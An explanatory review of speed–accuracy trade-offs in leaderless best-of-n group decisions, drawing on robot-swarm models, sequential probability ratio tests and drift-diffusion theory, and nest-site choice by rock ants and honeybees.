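# Speed and accuracy in best-of-n collective decisions by groups of robots, animals, people and software agents

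## What problem is the group solving, and how are speed and accuracy measured?

In a best-of-n problem, a group with no leader must agree on the best of n options when each member has only part of the information. A honeybee swarm faces this problem when it chooses a new nest, as does a team of robots when it chooses one place to work. Biologists study how animals make these choices, engineers program robots to make them, and physicists write equations for how opinions spread through a crowd.

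Much of this research concerns the speed–accuracy trade-off. Slower groups often choose better than faster ones because they can collect more evidence and correct more of their members' mistakes. But some changes make a group both faster and more accurate, and some groups are slow only because they are stuck. Haste doesn't explain every mistake, and whether it explains a particular one can depend on what the researcher timed and what the researcher counted as a correct choice.

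Parker and Zhang (2009), in *Cooperative Decision-Making in Decentralized Multiple-Robot Systems*, define the problem for a team of robots as unanimously choosing the item on a list that scores highest on some measure. Optimal choice is intractable for a large team without a central controller, so they settled for a biologically inspired method that makes good choices. Their physical robots picked the best alternative at least 80% of the time and reached full agreement every time, although no robot compared two alternatives directly.

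People who work on language models usually use "best-of-n" differently, to mean sampling n answers from a model, scoring them all and keeping the one with the highest score. A single scorer evaluates every answer, so no agreement is needed.

### Two sites and a swarm of robots

*Efficient Decision-Making in a Self-Organizing Robot Swarm* (Valentini, Hamann and Dorigo, 2015) uses a simple case in which a swarm chooses between two sites. The robots start in a central nest, with one site on either side at equal distance. Site A has quality 1 and site B has quality 0.5. Quality could stand for brightness, the concentration of a chemical, or anything else a robot can sense. Each robot always has an opinion, meaning the site it currently supports, and these opinions are random at the start.

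Every robot then repeats the same cycle. It travels to the site it supports, explores it and takes one noisy reading of its quality. Back in the nest, it wanders about and broadcasts its opinion to any robot within 10 or 20 centimetres. It broadcasts for longer if the reading was higher. In the version that Valentini, Hamann and Dorigo ran on 100 small robots, the average was 8.4 minutes for a site of quality 1 and half that for a site of quality 0.5. The robot then records its neighbours' opinions for three seconds, updates its own and leaves for the site it now supports.

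The advertising step is where the better site gains its edge. Suppose the swarm is evenly split. A's supporters advertise for twice as long as B's, so at any moment about twice as many of them are advertising, and two thirds of the messages a robot hears favour A. In general, if a is the share of the group that supports the better option, and Q is the quality ratio (the worse option's quality divided by the better one's), then

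share of messages for the better option = a / (a + Q(1 − a)).

With a = 0.5 and Q = 0.5, this gives 0.5/0.75, or two thirds. With qualities of 1 and 0.9, the share drops to just under 53%, so a ratio near 1 makes the choice hard. The formula, from *Studying speed-accuracy trade-offs in best-of-n collective decision-making* (Reina, Njougouo and colleagues, 2023), ignores travel. Robots advertise nothing while they are away exploring, whichever site they support, and this reduces A's advantage. With trips of about six minutes, the average in the robot experiment, roughly 59% of messages in an evenly split swarm would be for A.

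A separate rule determines how a robot updates its opinion from the messages it receives. Under the voter rule, it copies the opinion of one neighbour picked at random. Under the majority rule, it adopts the opinion held by most of the neighbours it has sampled, usually counting its own opinion as well; in the 2015 design, a tie leaves its opinion unchanged. Valentini, Hamann and Dorigo point out that the swarm needs both quality-dependent advertising and an update rule. A majority rule alone would push the swarm to agree, but on either site. The update rule is needed because advertising alone would fill the nest with messages for A without changing any robot's opinion.

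If every robot visited all the sites and compared them directly, its choice would be more sensitive to noisy readings. Each robot would need only two trips for two sites, but another trip for every site added. In house-hunting honeybee swarms, most bees visit only one or two of the candidate nests, yet the swarm still chooses among all of them.

The equal distances in this example also matter. If B is nearby and A is at the far end of the arena, robots will return from B more often, so B gains support that has nothing to do with its quality. Valentini, Ferrante and Dorigo (2017), in *The Best-of-n Problem in Robot Swarms*, therefore separate an option's quality from its cost, which they define as the average time a robot needs to take one reading of it. "Best" then means whatever compromise between quality and cost the designer has in mind. Their review found only two lines of work on this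 case. For choices among more than two options, it found only one experiment, with seven paths through a maze, and one theoretical analysis, of three options. Two options remain the usual test, according to Madin, York and colleagues (2026) in *Collective Ranking of Environmental Signals through Gaussian Belief Propagation*, which studies a harder task in which a team ranks 40 locations by signal strength. Most of what researchers know about speed and accuracy in best-of-n decisions therefore concerns choices between two options.

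### From single robots to the whole group

Following 100 robots one by one is laborious, so theorists usually write an equation for the group. They assume that the group is well mixed, meaning that each member is equally likely to meet any other, so the opinions it hears reflect the whole group, weighted by how much each side advertises. They also assume that the group is so large that chance effects average out. The result is a mean-field model, which tracks only the share of the group that favors each option.

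The voter rule is the easiest example. To simplify the arithmetic, suppose that all members update at the same moment, although real groups do not. Each member copies one message, so A's share of supporters in the next round equals its share of messages in this one. From an even split with Q = 0.5, the odds in favour of A double each round, and its support rises from 50% to 67%, then 80%, 89% and 94%. With Q = 0.9, the odds grow by only a ninth each round, so reaching 94% takes far longer.

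An equilibrium is a split that does not change once reached. Under the voter rule there are two, everyone for A and everyone for B. The group can stay at B because nobody is left to advertise A. The all-A equilibrium is stable, because if a few members switch to B, the group drifts back to A. The all-B equilibrium is unstable, because if a few members switch to A, they advertise for longer and win converts, who win more converts until the whole group is for A.

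The majority rule behaves differently. In its extreme version, each member hears the whole group and adopts whichever opinion has more messages behind it. A has more than half the messages when its share of supporters exceeds Q/(1 + Q), which is one third when Q = 0.5. A group that starts above this share goes to A, and one that starts below it goes to B. Both kinds of agreement are now stable, with the unstable balance point between them. The set of starting splits that lead to an outcome is called its basin of attraction, by analogy with the land that drains into one river.

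Suppose 30% of a group initially supports A, and A gets 46% of the messages. Under the voter rule, support for A grows because 46% is more than 30%, and A goes on to win. Under the majority rule, A loses because 46% is less than half, and everyone adopts B. When the choice is harder, the better option needs even more initial support to win under the majority rule, a little over 47% when Q = 0.9. Other models have a stable equilibrium in which both opinions persist indefinitely, leaving the group deadlocked.

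Mean-field models leave out chance, but in a real group of 100 robots, a random run of messages for B can carry the group over the balance point. Valentini, Ferrante and colleagues (2016), in *Collective decision with 100 Kilobots*, therefore paired their equations with simulations that draw each robot's next move at random. In these simulations, the probability of choosing A rises smoothly across the border between the two basins instead of jumping. The voter rule is guaranteed to reach the better option only in an infinite group. The real robots followed the course the equations predicted, but about three times more slowly, probably because they got in each other's way and did not mix as well as the model assumes.

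### When has a group decided, and when is it right?

Valentini, Ferrante and Dorigo count a swarm of N robots as having decided once at least (1 − δ)N of them favour the same option. The designer chooses the tolerance δ, which must be well below one half. For example, the swarm must be unanimous if δ is 0, but 90% agreement is enough if δ is 0.1. Stopping short of unanimity can be useful when the options' qualities can change, because the remaining dissenters keep visiting other options and may find that one has improved.

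Researchers require different levels of agreement before they count a decision as made. Reina and colleagues stop timing only when every member of a simulated group agrees. Valentini and colleagues did the same in their simulations but required only 90% agreement among physical robots, because flat batteries and stuck motors left a few unable to change their opinions. Zakir, Carletti and colleagues (2025), in *Bio-inspired decision making in robot swarms under biases*, used a 75% threshold when they measured accuracy.

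These choices have a large effect on decision time. In the voter-rule example with Q = 0.5, support for A passes 90% after four rounds and 99% after seven. With Q = 0.9, it takes 21 and 44 rounds. Two studies of the same group could therefore correctly report times that differ by about a factor of two. If the threshold is low, a temporary swing can count as a decision. Some of the swarms that Zakir and colleagues simulated under the voter rule hovered near an even split and occasionally drifted past 75% for the better option. Those runs counted as accurate, even though the swarm was still being pulled back towards indecision.

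Accuracy has two common definitions. One is the probability that the group settles on the best option. The other, used in mean-field models without randomness, is the size of the best option's basin of attraction, meaning the range of starting splits that lead to it. A wider range means a more accurate method. Valentini and colleagues report both measures. They tend to move together, but the first depends on how the experimenter starts each run. For example, under the majority rule with Q = 0.5, the better option wins whenever more than a third of the group starts out favoring it. A large group will therefore be wrong about a third of the time if the starting split is drawn at random, as in the simulations by Reina and colleagues, but hardly ever if every run starts from an even split.

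Measured accuracy depends on how undecided attempts are counted and on how long each attempt may last. Suppose two swarms each make the same choice 100 times, with an hour allowed per attempt. Swarm X always decides, and picks the better site 80 times. Swarm Y decides in 75 attempts, picks the better site in 72 of them, and is still split in the other 25 when the hour is up. X is more accurate over all attempts, by 80% to 72%, but Y is more accurate over the attempts that ended in a decision, by 96% to 80%. If a second hour were allowed and Y completed its remaining 25 attempts with the same rate of success, Y would lead by 96% to 80% on both measures, even though neither swarm had changed its behaviour.

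When an accuracy measure includes a time limit, decisions made too late count as inaccurate. Zakir and colleagues, for example, require 75% of the swarm to support the best option within 200,000 time steps, or 110 minutes for their simulated robots. This is a sensible requirement for a machine with a job to do, but a low score may come from wrong decisions or from late ones, and more time would help only with the late ones.

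Deadlock also complicates the measurement of decision time, because a group that never decides has no decision time. Reina and colleagues leave those cases blank on their chart. Averaging only the finished runs makes a group like Y look faster than it is, because its slowest attempts are left out. The average also depends on whether time is measured until any decision or only until a correct one. If a group agrees quickly on the worse site but slowly on the better one, its average time will be shorter under the first measure than under the second.

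Two further measures, cohesion and value, describe the outcome. Cohesion is the share of the group that supports the majority opinion, so a swarm can pass a 75% threshold with 76% or 99% support. Value is the quality of the option the group ends up with, so the same gap in accuracy matters more when the options differ more in quality. If the sites have qualities 1 and 0.5, X averages a value of 0.90 and Y averages 0.98 when given their two hours. If the qualities are 1 and 0.9, the averages are 0.98 and 0.996, and few users would wait an extra hour for that difference.

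*Non-linear inhibitory responses enhance performance in collective decision-making* (March-Pons, Pastor-Satorras and Miguel, 2025) describes a case in which the measures disagree. It simulates honeybees choosing between nest sites of quality 9 and 10, where supporters of one site send stop signals to supporters of the other. In one version the bees respond in proportion to the signals, and in the other they largely ignore them until about a third of the swarm is sending them. The second version settled sooner and ended with a larger share of bees at the better site when that site won, but it picked the better site less often. The paper uses "decision accuracy" for the share of bees at the better site, which is closer to cohesion, so a reader who relied on that term alone would wrongly conclude that the second version was better at picking the right site.

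March-Pons and colleagues calculate a single score by multiplying that share by the probability of picking the better site and dividing by the time taken. The threshold version scores best at nearly every setting they tried. But halving both the decision time and the probability of picking the better site leaves the score unchanged. That trade-off may be reasonable for two nests of nearly equal quality, but it would be a poor one if the worse site were likely to flood.

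## Why does gathering evidence for longer make a group more accurate?

A single noisy reading can favour the wrong site. Over many readings the errors partly cancel while the real difference between the sites keeps adding up, so the total is a better guide than any one reading. In the 1940s, statisticians worked out how long one observer should keep taking readings when choosing between two options, and biologists and engineers now use their answer as a benchmark for groups.

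### A running total and two thresholds

Suppose a scout repeatedly compares readings from two sites, and each comparison favours the better site 60% of the time. If the scout decides in advance to make 47 comparisons and choose the site that wins the majority, it will be wrong about 8% of the time. But if site A wins 12 of the first 14, the scout will still make the other 33, even though they are very unlikely to change the result.

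The sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in 1943, avoids this waste. After each observation, the scout works out how much more likely that observation would be if A were better than if B were better. It adds the logarithm of this ratio to a running total and stops when the total passes an upper or a lower threshold. Here, a comparison that favours A is 1.5 times as likely if A is better (0.6/0.4), so it adds about 0.41. One that favours B subtracts the same amount. To keep errors below 10%, the scout needs odds of nine to one, so the thresholds are plus and minus log 9, or about 2.2. The scout therefore stops when one site is six comparisons ahead. It is then wrong about 8% of the time, as before, but after only 25 comparisons on average. Dandach, Carli and Bullo (2010) explain in *Accuracy and Decision Time for Sequential Decision Aggregation* that no other sequential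 test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average, which makes this test a benchmark.

When observations are small and frequent, the running total moves almost smoothly, and the test becomes the drift-diffusion model. Over a short time dt, the evidence x changes by

dx = A dt + c dW.

The drift A is the average rate at which evidence for the better option builds up, c is the strength of the noise, and dW is a random step with mean zero and variance dt. The evidence starts at zero. If it reaches +z first, the decider picks the better option, and if it reaches −z first, the worse one. Srivastava and Leonard (2014), in *Collective Decision-Making in Ideal Networks*, give the formulas for how often this goes wrong and how long it takes:

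error rate = 1 / (1 + exp(2Az/c²))

mean decision time = (z/A) × tanh(Az/c²)

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1, so with a high threshold the mean time is close to z/A, the time drift alone would take to reach the threshold.

With A = 0.1, c = 1 and thresholds at ±10, the decider chooses wrongly in 11.9% of decisions and takes 76 time units on average. Thresholds at ±20 cut the error rate to 1.8% but raise the average time to 193 units. At ±30, the error rate is 0.2% and the average time is 299 units. The first 117 extra units therefore lower the error rate by about ten percentage points, and the next 106 lower it by less than two.

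Accuracy improves with time because the effect of drift grows faster than the effect of noise. After t units, drift has moved the evidence by At on average, while noise has scattered it by about c√t. In this example both equal 10 after 100 units, but after 400 units the drift has contributed 40 and the noise only 20. A decider also reaches a given accuracy sooner if it stops when the evidence is strong enough. If it had to answer at a fixed time, it would need 139 units instead of 76 to reduce its error rate to 11.9%.

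A harder choice has a smaller drift. If A falls to 0.05 and the thresholds stay at ±10, errors rise to 26.9% and the mean time rises to 92 units. The difficulty of the choice causes both changes, so comparing only the two results could wrongly suggest that slowness makes decisions worse. Reducing errors to 11.9% again would require doubling the thresholds, which would raise the mean time to 305 units, four times as long as in the easier case.

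### What a group gains by pooling evidence

If four members observe the same two sites and average their evidence at every moment, and their noise is independent, the average has the same drift as before but a quarter of the noise variance. The group can then reach an error rate of 11.9% with thresholds of ±2.5, which takes about 19 units instead of 76. With thresholds of ±5, it makes 1.8% errors in 48 units, so it is both faster and more accurate than one member at ±10. Pooling doesn't reduce the total amount of observing, though, because four members observing for 19 units each add up to the same 76 units as one member.

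The gain shrinks quickly when members make the same mistakes. If the correlation between any two members' noise is ρ, the variance of the average is c²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n for a group of n. With ρ = 0.5, four members need 48 units to reach an error rate of 11.9%, and no group can reach that rate in less than 38. Scouts that inspect the same corner of a nest have this problem, and so does a single robot that takes several readings close together. Khaluf (2022), in *Robot Swarms Decide under Perception Errors in Best-of-N Problems*, cites earlier work in which robots judging how a feature was spread over an arena could be more accurate with fewer observations, because taking fewer reduced the correlation between readings from nearby places.

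A consistent bias is worse, because waiting makes it more harmful. Suppose the true drift is 0.1 but faulty sensors shift it to −0.05. The decider then picks the worse option 73% of the time with thresholds at ±10, and 88% of the time with thresholds at ±20. Khaluf simulated swarms in which some robots overestimated a site's quality and others underestimated it. The robots compared their readings with those of neighbours that had visited the same site, classified themselves as accurate or not, and gave less weight to the opinions of inaccurate robots. A method based on the average distance between readings generally classified robots better than one that sorted the readings into three clusters. But the distance method required every robot to know the size of the sensor error beforehand, and it became less reliable as the swarm got smaller.

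Perfect pooling also assumes that everyone hears everyone else at once. In Srivastava and Leonard's model, each member of a network continually blends its evidence with its neighbours' while adding new observations. If the network is connected, every member's evidence eventually behaves like the pooled average. With a high decision threshold, a member then takes about as long to decide as it would alone, but its error rate falls exponentially with the size of the group.

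At lower thresholds, a member's position affects its speed and accuracy. In one of their examples, a group of nine has one central member and four at the edge. With a drift of 0.1 and a threshold of 3 for everyone, their approximation gives the central member an error rate of about 1.1% and a decision time of 25 units, compared with about 3.2% and 18 units for a member at the edge. The member at the edge decides sooner because its evidence contains more local noise, which can push the evidence over the threshold early. It would need a higher threshold than the central member to be equally accurate.

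### Combining verdicts instead of evidence

Srivastava and Leonard assume that members keep observing and sharing evidence after they decide. In many groups, members stop when they decide and announce only their choice. *Decision Dynamics in Groups with Interacting Members* (Caginalp and Doiron, 2017) studies two such members. Whichever decides first gives the other's evidence a single push towards the same choice. In their model, one member's evidence drifts towards option "+" and the other's towards "−".

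If the push is zero, the "+" decider does best with a very high threshold, because that makes its own choice reliable and it can't affect its partner's. If the push is strong enough, both are most likely to end up at "+" when the "+" decider sets its threshold below its partner's. In the paper's example, lowering the threshold from 1 to 0.5 would raise the "+" decider's own error rate from 32% to 41%. But it would also decide first more often, and only the first to decide can influence the other. In simulations of larger groups, a small vocal minority had a large influence in the same way. The model measures agreement on "+", whether or not "+" is right, so a hasty member that is misinformed can spread its mistake to others.

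Dandach and colleagues remove this influence. Each member runs its own sequential test on independent observations and sends its verdict to a central counter, which decides once q verdicts agree. The researchers focus on the "fastest" rule, where q is 1, and the "majority" rule, where q is just over half the group. Applying both rules to the running example shows how much a group loses by sharing verdicts instead of evidence. Here the group has five members, and each member that works separately uses thresholds of ±10.

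| Method | Errors | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| One member alone | 11.9% | 76 |
| First of five to decide | 11.9% | 28 |
| Majority of five verdicts | 1.4% | 77 |
| Five pool their evidence, thresholds ±2 | 11.9% | 15 |
| Five pool their evidence, thresholds ±4.25 | 1.4% | 41 |

Going with the first verdict saves time without reducing accuracy, because in this symmetrical model early verdicts are as reliable as late ones. Waiting for a majority takes about as long as one member alone but removes most of the errors. Pooling the evidence is roughly twice as fast as either rule at the same error rate, because verdicts leave out how close each call was and what the undecided members have seen so far.

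A group that follows the fastest rule could give its members stricter thresholds, so the table doesn't settle which rule a group should use. Dandach and colleagues therefore adjusted the members' thresholds until both rules produced the same group error rate, and then compared the decision times. When they required very high accuracy, the majority rule was always quicker. When they allowed 5% errors, the fastest rule was quicker in small groups, and the majority rule was quicker from five members up. When they allowed 10%, the majority rule was quicker from nine members up. A large group can let its members decide hastily if it takes a majority vote, but a small group that can tolerate some errors may do better with stricter thresholds and the fastest rule.

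The fastest rule can fail badly if members need less evidence for one option than for the other. If each member accepts B on slight evidence but needs a lot to accept A, the earliest verdicts will tend to be for B. In a large enough group, somebody always reports at the earliest possible moment, so the group's accuracy depends only on which verdicts are likely at that moment. If those verdicts are more often wrong than right, the group's error rate approaches 100% as the group grows, even if each member is usually right when allowed to finish gathering evidence.

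Majority rule also has weaknesses. With an even number of members, the votes can split equally. If the rule demands more than a bare majority, the group may never decide even when its size is odd. Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell (2021), in *Frontiers in Collective Intelligence*, summarise a talk in which James Marshall, who studies insect colonies and robot swarms, argued that the usual case for majorities wrongly treats members' errors as independent. He also pointed out that some errors do more harm than others. For a foraging meerkat, a false alarm means a short break from feeding, but a missed predator can be fatal, so waiting for half the group to raise the alarm would be a poor rule. Marshall proposed setting the required number of votes according to how harmful each kind of error is, and ants use similar thresholds when they choose a nest.

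### Can an insect colony run this test?

Nothing in an insect colony keeps a running total of the evidence. Marshall, Bogacz and colleagues (2009), in *On optimal decision-making in brains and social insect colonies*, argued that a colony can still come close to the optimal test. They borrowed the idea from neuroscience, where groups of neurons accumulate evidence for rival options. In a colony, the number of scouts committed to each site corresponds to the accumulated evidence. *A Mechanism for Value-Sensitive Decision-Making* notes that the interactions between neurons in a brain circuit and between animals in a group look very similar.

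The optimal test depends on the difference between the sites' totals, so counting each site's scouts is not enough. If each site gained supporters independently and the first to reach a fixed number won, the decision would be a race, and the runner-up's closeness would not affect the result. For the scout whose comparisons are right 60% of the time, a race to 24 favourable comparisons is about as accurate as requiring a lead of six, but it takes 40 comparisons on average instead of 25. For the difference to affect the decision, supporters of each site have to reduce support for the other, for instance by winning over its scouts or stopping them from recruiting. According to Millhouse and colleagues, the theory suggested that honeybees would need this kind of mutual inhibition, and researchers did find a stop signal in real swarms.

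The strength of this competition also matters. If it is too strong, a small early lead reinforces itself and later evidence has little effect, while if it is too weak, the colony gradually loses its early evidence as scouts drop out. The claim is therefore that a colony can approximate the optimal test if there are two options, their supporters compete directly, and this competition is properly balanced against the natural loss of scouts. A real colony may not meet these conditions.

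Experiments support the claim that a colony can compare sites even if its members don't. In *How collective comparisons emerge without individual comparisons of the options*, researchers prevented individual house-hunting ants from comparing nests. The colonies chose as quickly and as accurately as they did when comparisons were possible. In a similar experiment with honeybees, researchers removed the scouts that had visited both nest boxes, about 18% of all scouts, and the swarms still chose without delay. However, the boxes were of equal quality, so comparing them would have been of little use.

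It is less clear whether a colony should use this test at all. As two options become equally good, the drift falls to zero and the mean decision time approaches z²/c². With thresholds at ±20, that limit is 400 time units, compared with 193 when the drift A is 0.1. The test is slowest when the choice matters least because it treats every error as equally bad, regardless of the difference in quality. Marshall had expected bees to show longer conflicts and more stop signals when choosing between equally good sites, but he came to think that they do better to recognise the tie quickly and pick a site at random.

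Ants depart from the model in a related way. *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants* cites earlier experiments in which single ants took longer to move when the two nests were similar, as expected with a fixed threshold, but whole colonies took less time. The experimenters timed the whole move, including the time spent carrying out the decision, so the result doesn't rule out a sequential test. But it is hard to reconcile with a colony that always waits for the same amount of evidence.

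### Fifty robots and two dangerous areas

Robots allow a more direct test of pooling, because an engineer can control what information they share. Aguirre, Atasoy Bingöl and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Decentralized Decision-making for Multi-Robot Systems*, simulated 50 robots that had to agree which of two areas was safer. Hazardous events occurred at random in both areas, with an average gap of 20,000 time steps in the safer one. In the other area, the average gap was 10,000 steps in the easy version of the task and 15,000 in the difficult version. If quality means the average gap, the ratio of the worse area's quality to the better area's is 0.5 in the easy version and 0.75 in the difficult one.

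Each robot keeps a Bayesian estimate of the gap between events in each area and updates it with every event it observes. To do this, it stores only two numbers per area, the count of events and the sum of the waiting times. It also calculates a 95% confidence interval around each estimate. The robot forms an opinion when the intervals for the two areas are clearly apart, and withdraws it if they overlap again. Back in the nest, robots broadcast their opinions for longer when they are more confident, and they choose which area to visit next by applying the majority rule to their neighbours' opinions.

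Aguirre and colleagues compared this design with one in which robots didn't communicate and another in which they shared their estimates as well as their opinions. Some runs ended when all 50 robots held the same opinion, and others ended when every robot held some opinion, even if they disagreed. They ran each combination of design and stopping rule 64 times.

Robots that shared only opinions always reached the right consensus in both environments. Robots that didn't communicate did too, but they took longer.

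Sharing estimates saved much more time. In the easy environment, every robot typically had an opinion after about 400,000 steps, and consensus followed soon afterwards. When robots shared only their opinions, it took about 1.5 million steps for every robot to have an opinion, and 1.9 million on average to reach consensus. But a significant number of the swarms that shared estimates agreed on the more dangerous area. This risk was greater in the difficult environment, where early observations were more likely to be misleading.

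That is worse than we would expect from perfect pooling. Aguirre and colleagues explain that when one robot wins over another, it passes on its estimate along with its opinion, so a few unlucky early observations can mislead the whole swarm. Under perfect pooling, each member contributes new, independent evidence. Here, each robot averaged its estimates with those it received, without tracking where they came from. Its neighbours could then agree with it because they had absorbed the same observations, and in that case their votes would do little to check its opinion.

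When robots shared only opinions, stopping once every robot had an opinion was, as expected, faster but less accurate than waiting until they all agreed. In the easy environment, 55 of the 64 runs finished within 2 million steps under the first criterion and 44 under the second. Stopping earlier made the swarm slightly less accurate because some robots still held wrong opinions that they would later have corrected. The loss was larger in the difficult environment, although most robots were right there too. When robots shared estimates, the criterion made no difference. The swarm was already close to consensus, right or wrong, by the time every robot had an opinion, so waiting for agreement added almost no time for corrections.

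The robots also underestimated the gaps between events, but to a similar degree in both areas, so the ranking of the areas did not change. A shared bias like this does much less harm than one that favours the worse option.

### The cost of waiting

In that experiment, a robot could learn about a hazard only by exposing itself to one, so Aguirre and colleagues measured the number of events observed as well as the time taken. In the easy environment, robots that shared opinions observed fewer events than robots that worked alone. In the difficult environment, the medians were similar, but the worst runs without communication involved many more events. Taking longer is a disadvantage even when observing is safe, and a greater one if the options can change while the group deliberates.

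For a decider that faces one choice after another, a natural measure is the reward rate, or the number of correct decisions per unit of time. In a slightly simplified form of the definition that Srivastava and Leonard use, it is

reward rate = (1 − error rate) / (mean decision time + gap before the next choice + error rate × penalty time).

The penalty time is the extra delay after a mistake. With A = 0.1, c = 1, a gap of 50 units before the next choice and no penalty, a single decider's best threshold is only about 2.2. It then decides in 5 units and is wrong 39% of the time, which is little better than guessing. Accuracy matters little here because a mistake only means waiting for the next choice. If each mistake adds a further delay of 450 units, the best threshold rises to about 10.9, and the decider takes 87 units and makes 10% errors. Four members that pool their evidence under the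 same penalty should take 43 units and make 2.6% errors. They do best by using pooling partly to decide faster and partly to make fewer errors.

A swarm choosing a home doesn't get a new choice every few minutes, so reward rate suits it less well. Srivastava and Leonard also consider Bayes risk, which adds the expected decision time to the expected penalty for an error. This fits a single choice better, but someone still has to decide how large the penalty for a bad nest should be, measured in minutes.

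Waiting has a different drawback when a group is deciding when to act. A flock deciding when to migrate can't choose a day that has already passed, whereas a group choosing between two nests can usually go back to either one. Kao, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Timing decisions as the next frontier for collective intelligence*, found almost no research on how groups make timing decisions well, and they used simple simulations to show why findings about choosing a place may not apply to choosing a time.

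One simulation models animals feeding in an estuary that floods with the tide. The food gained increases steadily with time spent there, while the danger of being stranded grows exponentially. With the values chosen for the simulation, the ideal time to leave is 3 time units after arrival. Leaving two time units early reduces fitness by about 1.1 units, while leaving two late reduces it by about 4.4. Each animal signals when it judges it is time to leave, with some error, and the group leaves once half its members have signalled. Members' errors largely cancel out in a large group, so it can aim close to the ideal time, whereas a small group should aim earlier to be safe. An animal that learned its timing in a large group and then joined a small one would run a serious risk of leaving too late.

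In another simulation, groups of 1, 4 or 16 animals estimate the best moment to act. At every time step, each animal makes a noisy estimate, and the group averages all the estimates so far. For a choice of place, the error keeps falling as the group collects more estimates, but for a choice of time it falls at first and then rises steeply, because the group may work out the best moment only after it has passed. When the best moment varied around step 21, groups did best if they stopped collecting estimates before then. Larger groups did best to stop sooner, because their estimates were already good and another step would improve them less.

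## How do ants and honeybees trade speed against accuracy?

Rock ants (*Temnothorax albipennis*) live in crevices and other fragile cavities. When a colony's nest breaks, the queen and brood have no shelter until the colony moves, so it has to choose a new nest quickly. But if it moves too soon, it may end up in a poor one. These ants are a good test of whether animal groups give up accuracy for speed, because researchers can break a nest in the laboratory, offer a choice of new ones and time each stage of the move.

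### How a colony chooses and moves

After the nest breaks, a minority of the workers, known as scouts, look for a new site. A scout that finds a suitable one returns and leads another scout there. This slow process, called tandem running, teaches the follower the route. The follower inspects the site for itself and may then start leading others. Scouts recruit more readily to good sites (Stroeymeyt, Giurfa and Franks, 2010, *Improving Decision Speed, Accuracy and Group Cohesion through Early Information Gathering*), so the number of ants in a good site usually grows faster.

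Once the number of ants in a site reaches the quorum threshold, the scouts stop leading nestmates there by tandem running and start carrying them. Carrying is three times as fast and soon brings over the rest of the colony.

A low threshold saves time because fewer ants have to approve a site, but it makes the colony more likely to choose the worse site by chance. Suppose that each ant that settles in one of two new sites has a two in three chance of settling in the better one, and that the first site to reach the threshold wins. With a threshold of 1, the colony follows the first ant and is wrong a third of the time. With a threshold of 5, it is wrong about 14% of the time and decides after an average of seven ants have settled. With a threshold of 10, it is wrong about 6% of the time and needs an average of about 15 ants.

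Real ants are less independent than this. Each recruit inspects the site for itself, but it is led to the one its leader prefers, so if the worse site gains an early lead by chance, that lead can grow as more ants are recruited. A sharp quorum threshold limits the damage because the colony doesn't commit fully to a site that only a few ants have approved. *Quorum responses and consensus decision making* (2009) supports this view with a simple model. In the model, if an animal's chance of joining in rises steeply once enough others have done so, the group can agree on the best option without splitting and still adjust the balance between speed and accuracy.

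### What haste costs the ants

Rock ants adjust this trade-off to their conditions. In 2003, Nigel Franks and colleagues found that colonies choosing a nest in harsh conditions decided faster, were less discriminating and used lower quorum thresholds than colonies in benign conditions.

Franks and colleagues found that hurried ant colonies sometimes chose poor nests because they cut short their evaluation of the sites. The colonies had found all the alternatives before they began to move, which rules out the possibility that they left before any scout had found the good nest. This is the clearest evidence that ants give up accuracy for speed, because colonies made more mistakes on the same choice when they had less time.

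The lower threshold may have made only a minor contribution to the effect, as Masuda, O'shea-Wheller and colleagues (2015) note in *Computational model of collective nest selection by ants with heterogeneous acceptance thresholds*. Colonies that have lost their nest also send out more scouts and start recruiting sooner, and either change could speed up the decision.

The quorum threshold also affects how quickly the colony can move once it has decided. Ants that follow a tandem run learn the route and can become carriers, but the ants they carry do not learn it. A colony that waits for a large quorum therefore begins the move with more carriers. Franks and colleagues examined this effect in a 2009 paper, *Speed versus accuracy in decision-making ants*.

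Suppose a colony has to carry 120 ants and brood items, and each carrier moves one every four minutes. With a threshold of 5, carrying might start after 20 minutes, but five carriers would then need another 96 minutes, for a total of 116. With a threshold of 15, carrying might not start until 50 minutes, but 15 carriers would need only another 32, for a total of 82. The colony with the lower threshold would finish moving 34 minutes later and would be more likely to have chosen a bad nest.

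Rock ants can partly remedy this with reverse tandem runs, which some ants lead from the new nest back to the old one after carrying begins. The 2009 experiments showed that these runs can turn lost scouts into active helpers and keep the move fast. In the example, if reverse runs immediately raised the number of carriers from 5 to 15, the low-threshold colony would finish in 52 minutes. Whether a low quorum makes ants faster can therefore depend on whether the researcher measures the time to the quorum or to the end of the move.

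Haste can also split a colony. Franks, Richardson and colleagues (2013), in *Speed-cohesion trade-offs in collective decision making in ants*, studied 32 rock-ant colonies under different degrees of urgency. The nests were equally good, so no colony could choose wrongly, and measuring accuracy alone would have shown no harm from haste. Colonies under pressure decided quickly but were more likely to scatter among the nests, while colonies with more time stayed together.

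In this line of research, cohesion is not simply the share of ants in the most popular nest. Masuda and colleagues give the formula

C = 1 + (Σ pᵢ log pᵢ) / log n,

where pᵢ is the share of ants that end up in nest i and n is the number of nests. C is 1 when all the ants are together and 0 when they are evenly spread. With two nests, a 90–10 split scores 0.53 and a 70–30 split only 0.12, so the measure falls steeply as soon as a minority settles elsewhere.

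Masuda and colleagues reproduced the trade-off in simulations with two, four and six equally good nests. Sending out more scouts at the start, or making ants recruit sooner after accepting a nest, made the move faster but reduced cohesion. In both cases, several nests can gain recruits before any one has a clear lead. Stroeymeyt and colleagues occasionally saw real colonies that had split reunite within 24 hours, although the second move also takes time.

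### How a honeybee swarm knows when to leave

A honeybee swarm forms when a queen and about half of her colony leave their hive and cluster nearby, typically on a branch. *Stability of Choice in The Honey Bee Nest-Site Selection Process* (Nevai, Passino and Srinivasan, 2010) points out that bad weather and loss of energy threaten an exposed swarm, so it is also under time pressure. A few hundred scouts search for hollow trees and other cavities while thousands of bees wait.

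A scout that finds a good site returns and performs a waggle dance, a repeated figure of eight that signals to other bees the site's direction and distance. Seeley and Buhrman (2001) found that bees dance for longer and at a faster rate for better sites. The scout then revisits the site and dances again after each trip, with about 15 fewer circuits each time.

This steady decline magnifies differences in quality. If a scout's first dance has s circuits, and s is a multiple of 15, she performs s(s + 15)/30 circuits in total. A first dance of 90 circuits leads to a total of 315, while a first dance of 30 leads to only 45, so a threefold difference in the first dance becomes a sevenfold difference in advertising. Support for poor sites also fades sooner because their dancers retire earlier, and stop signals from rival scouts reduce it further.

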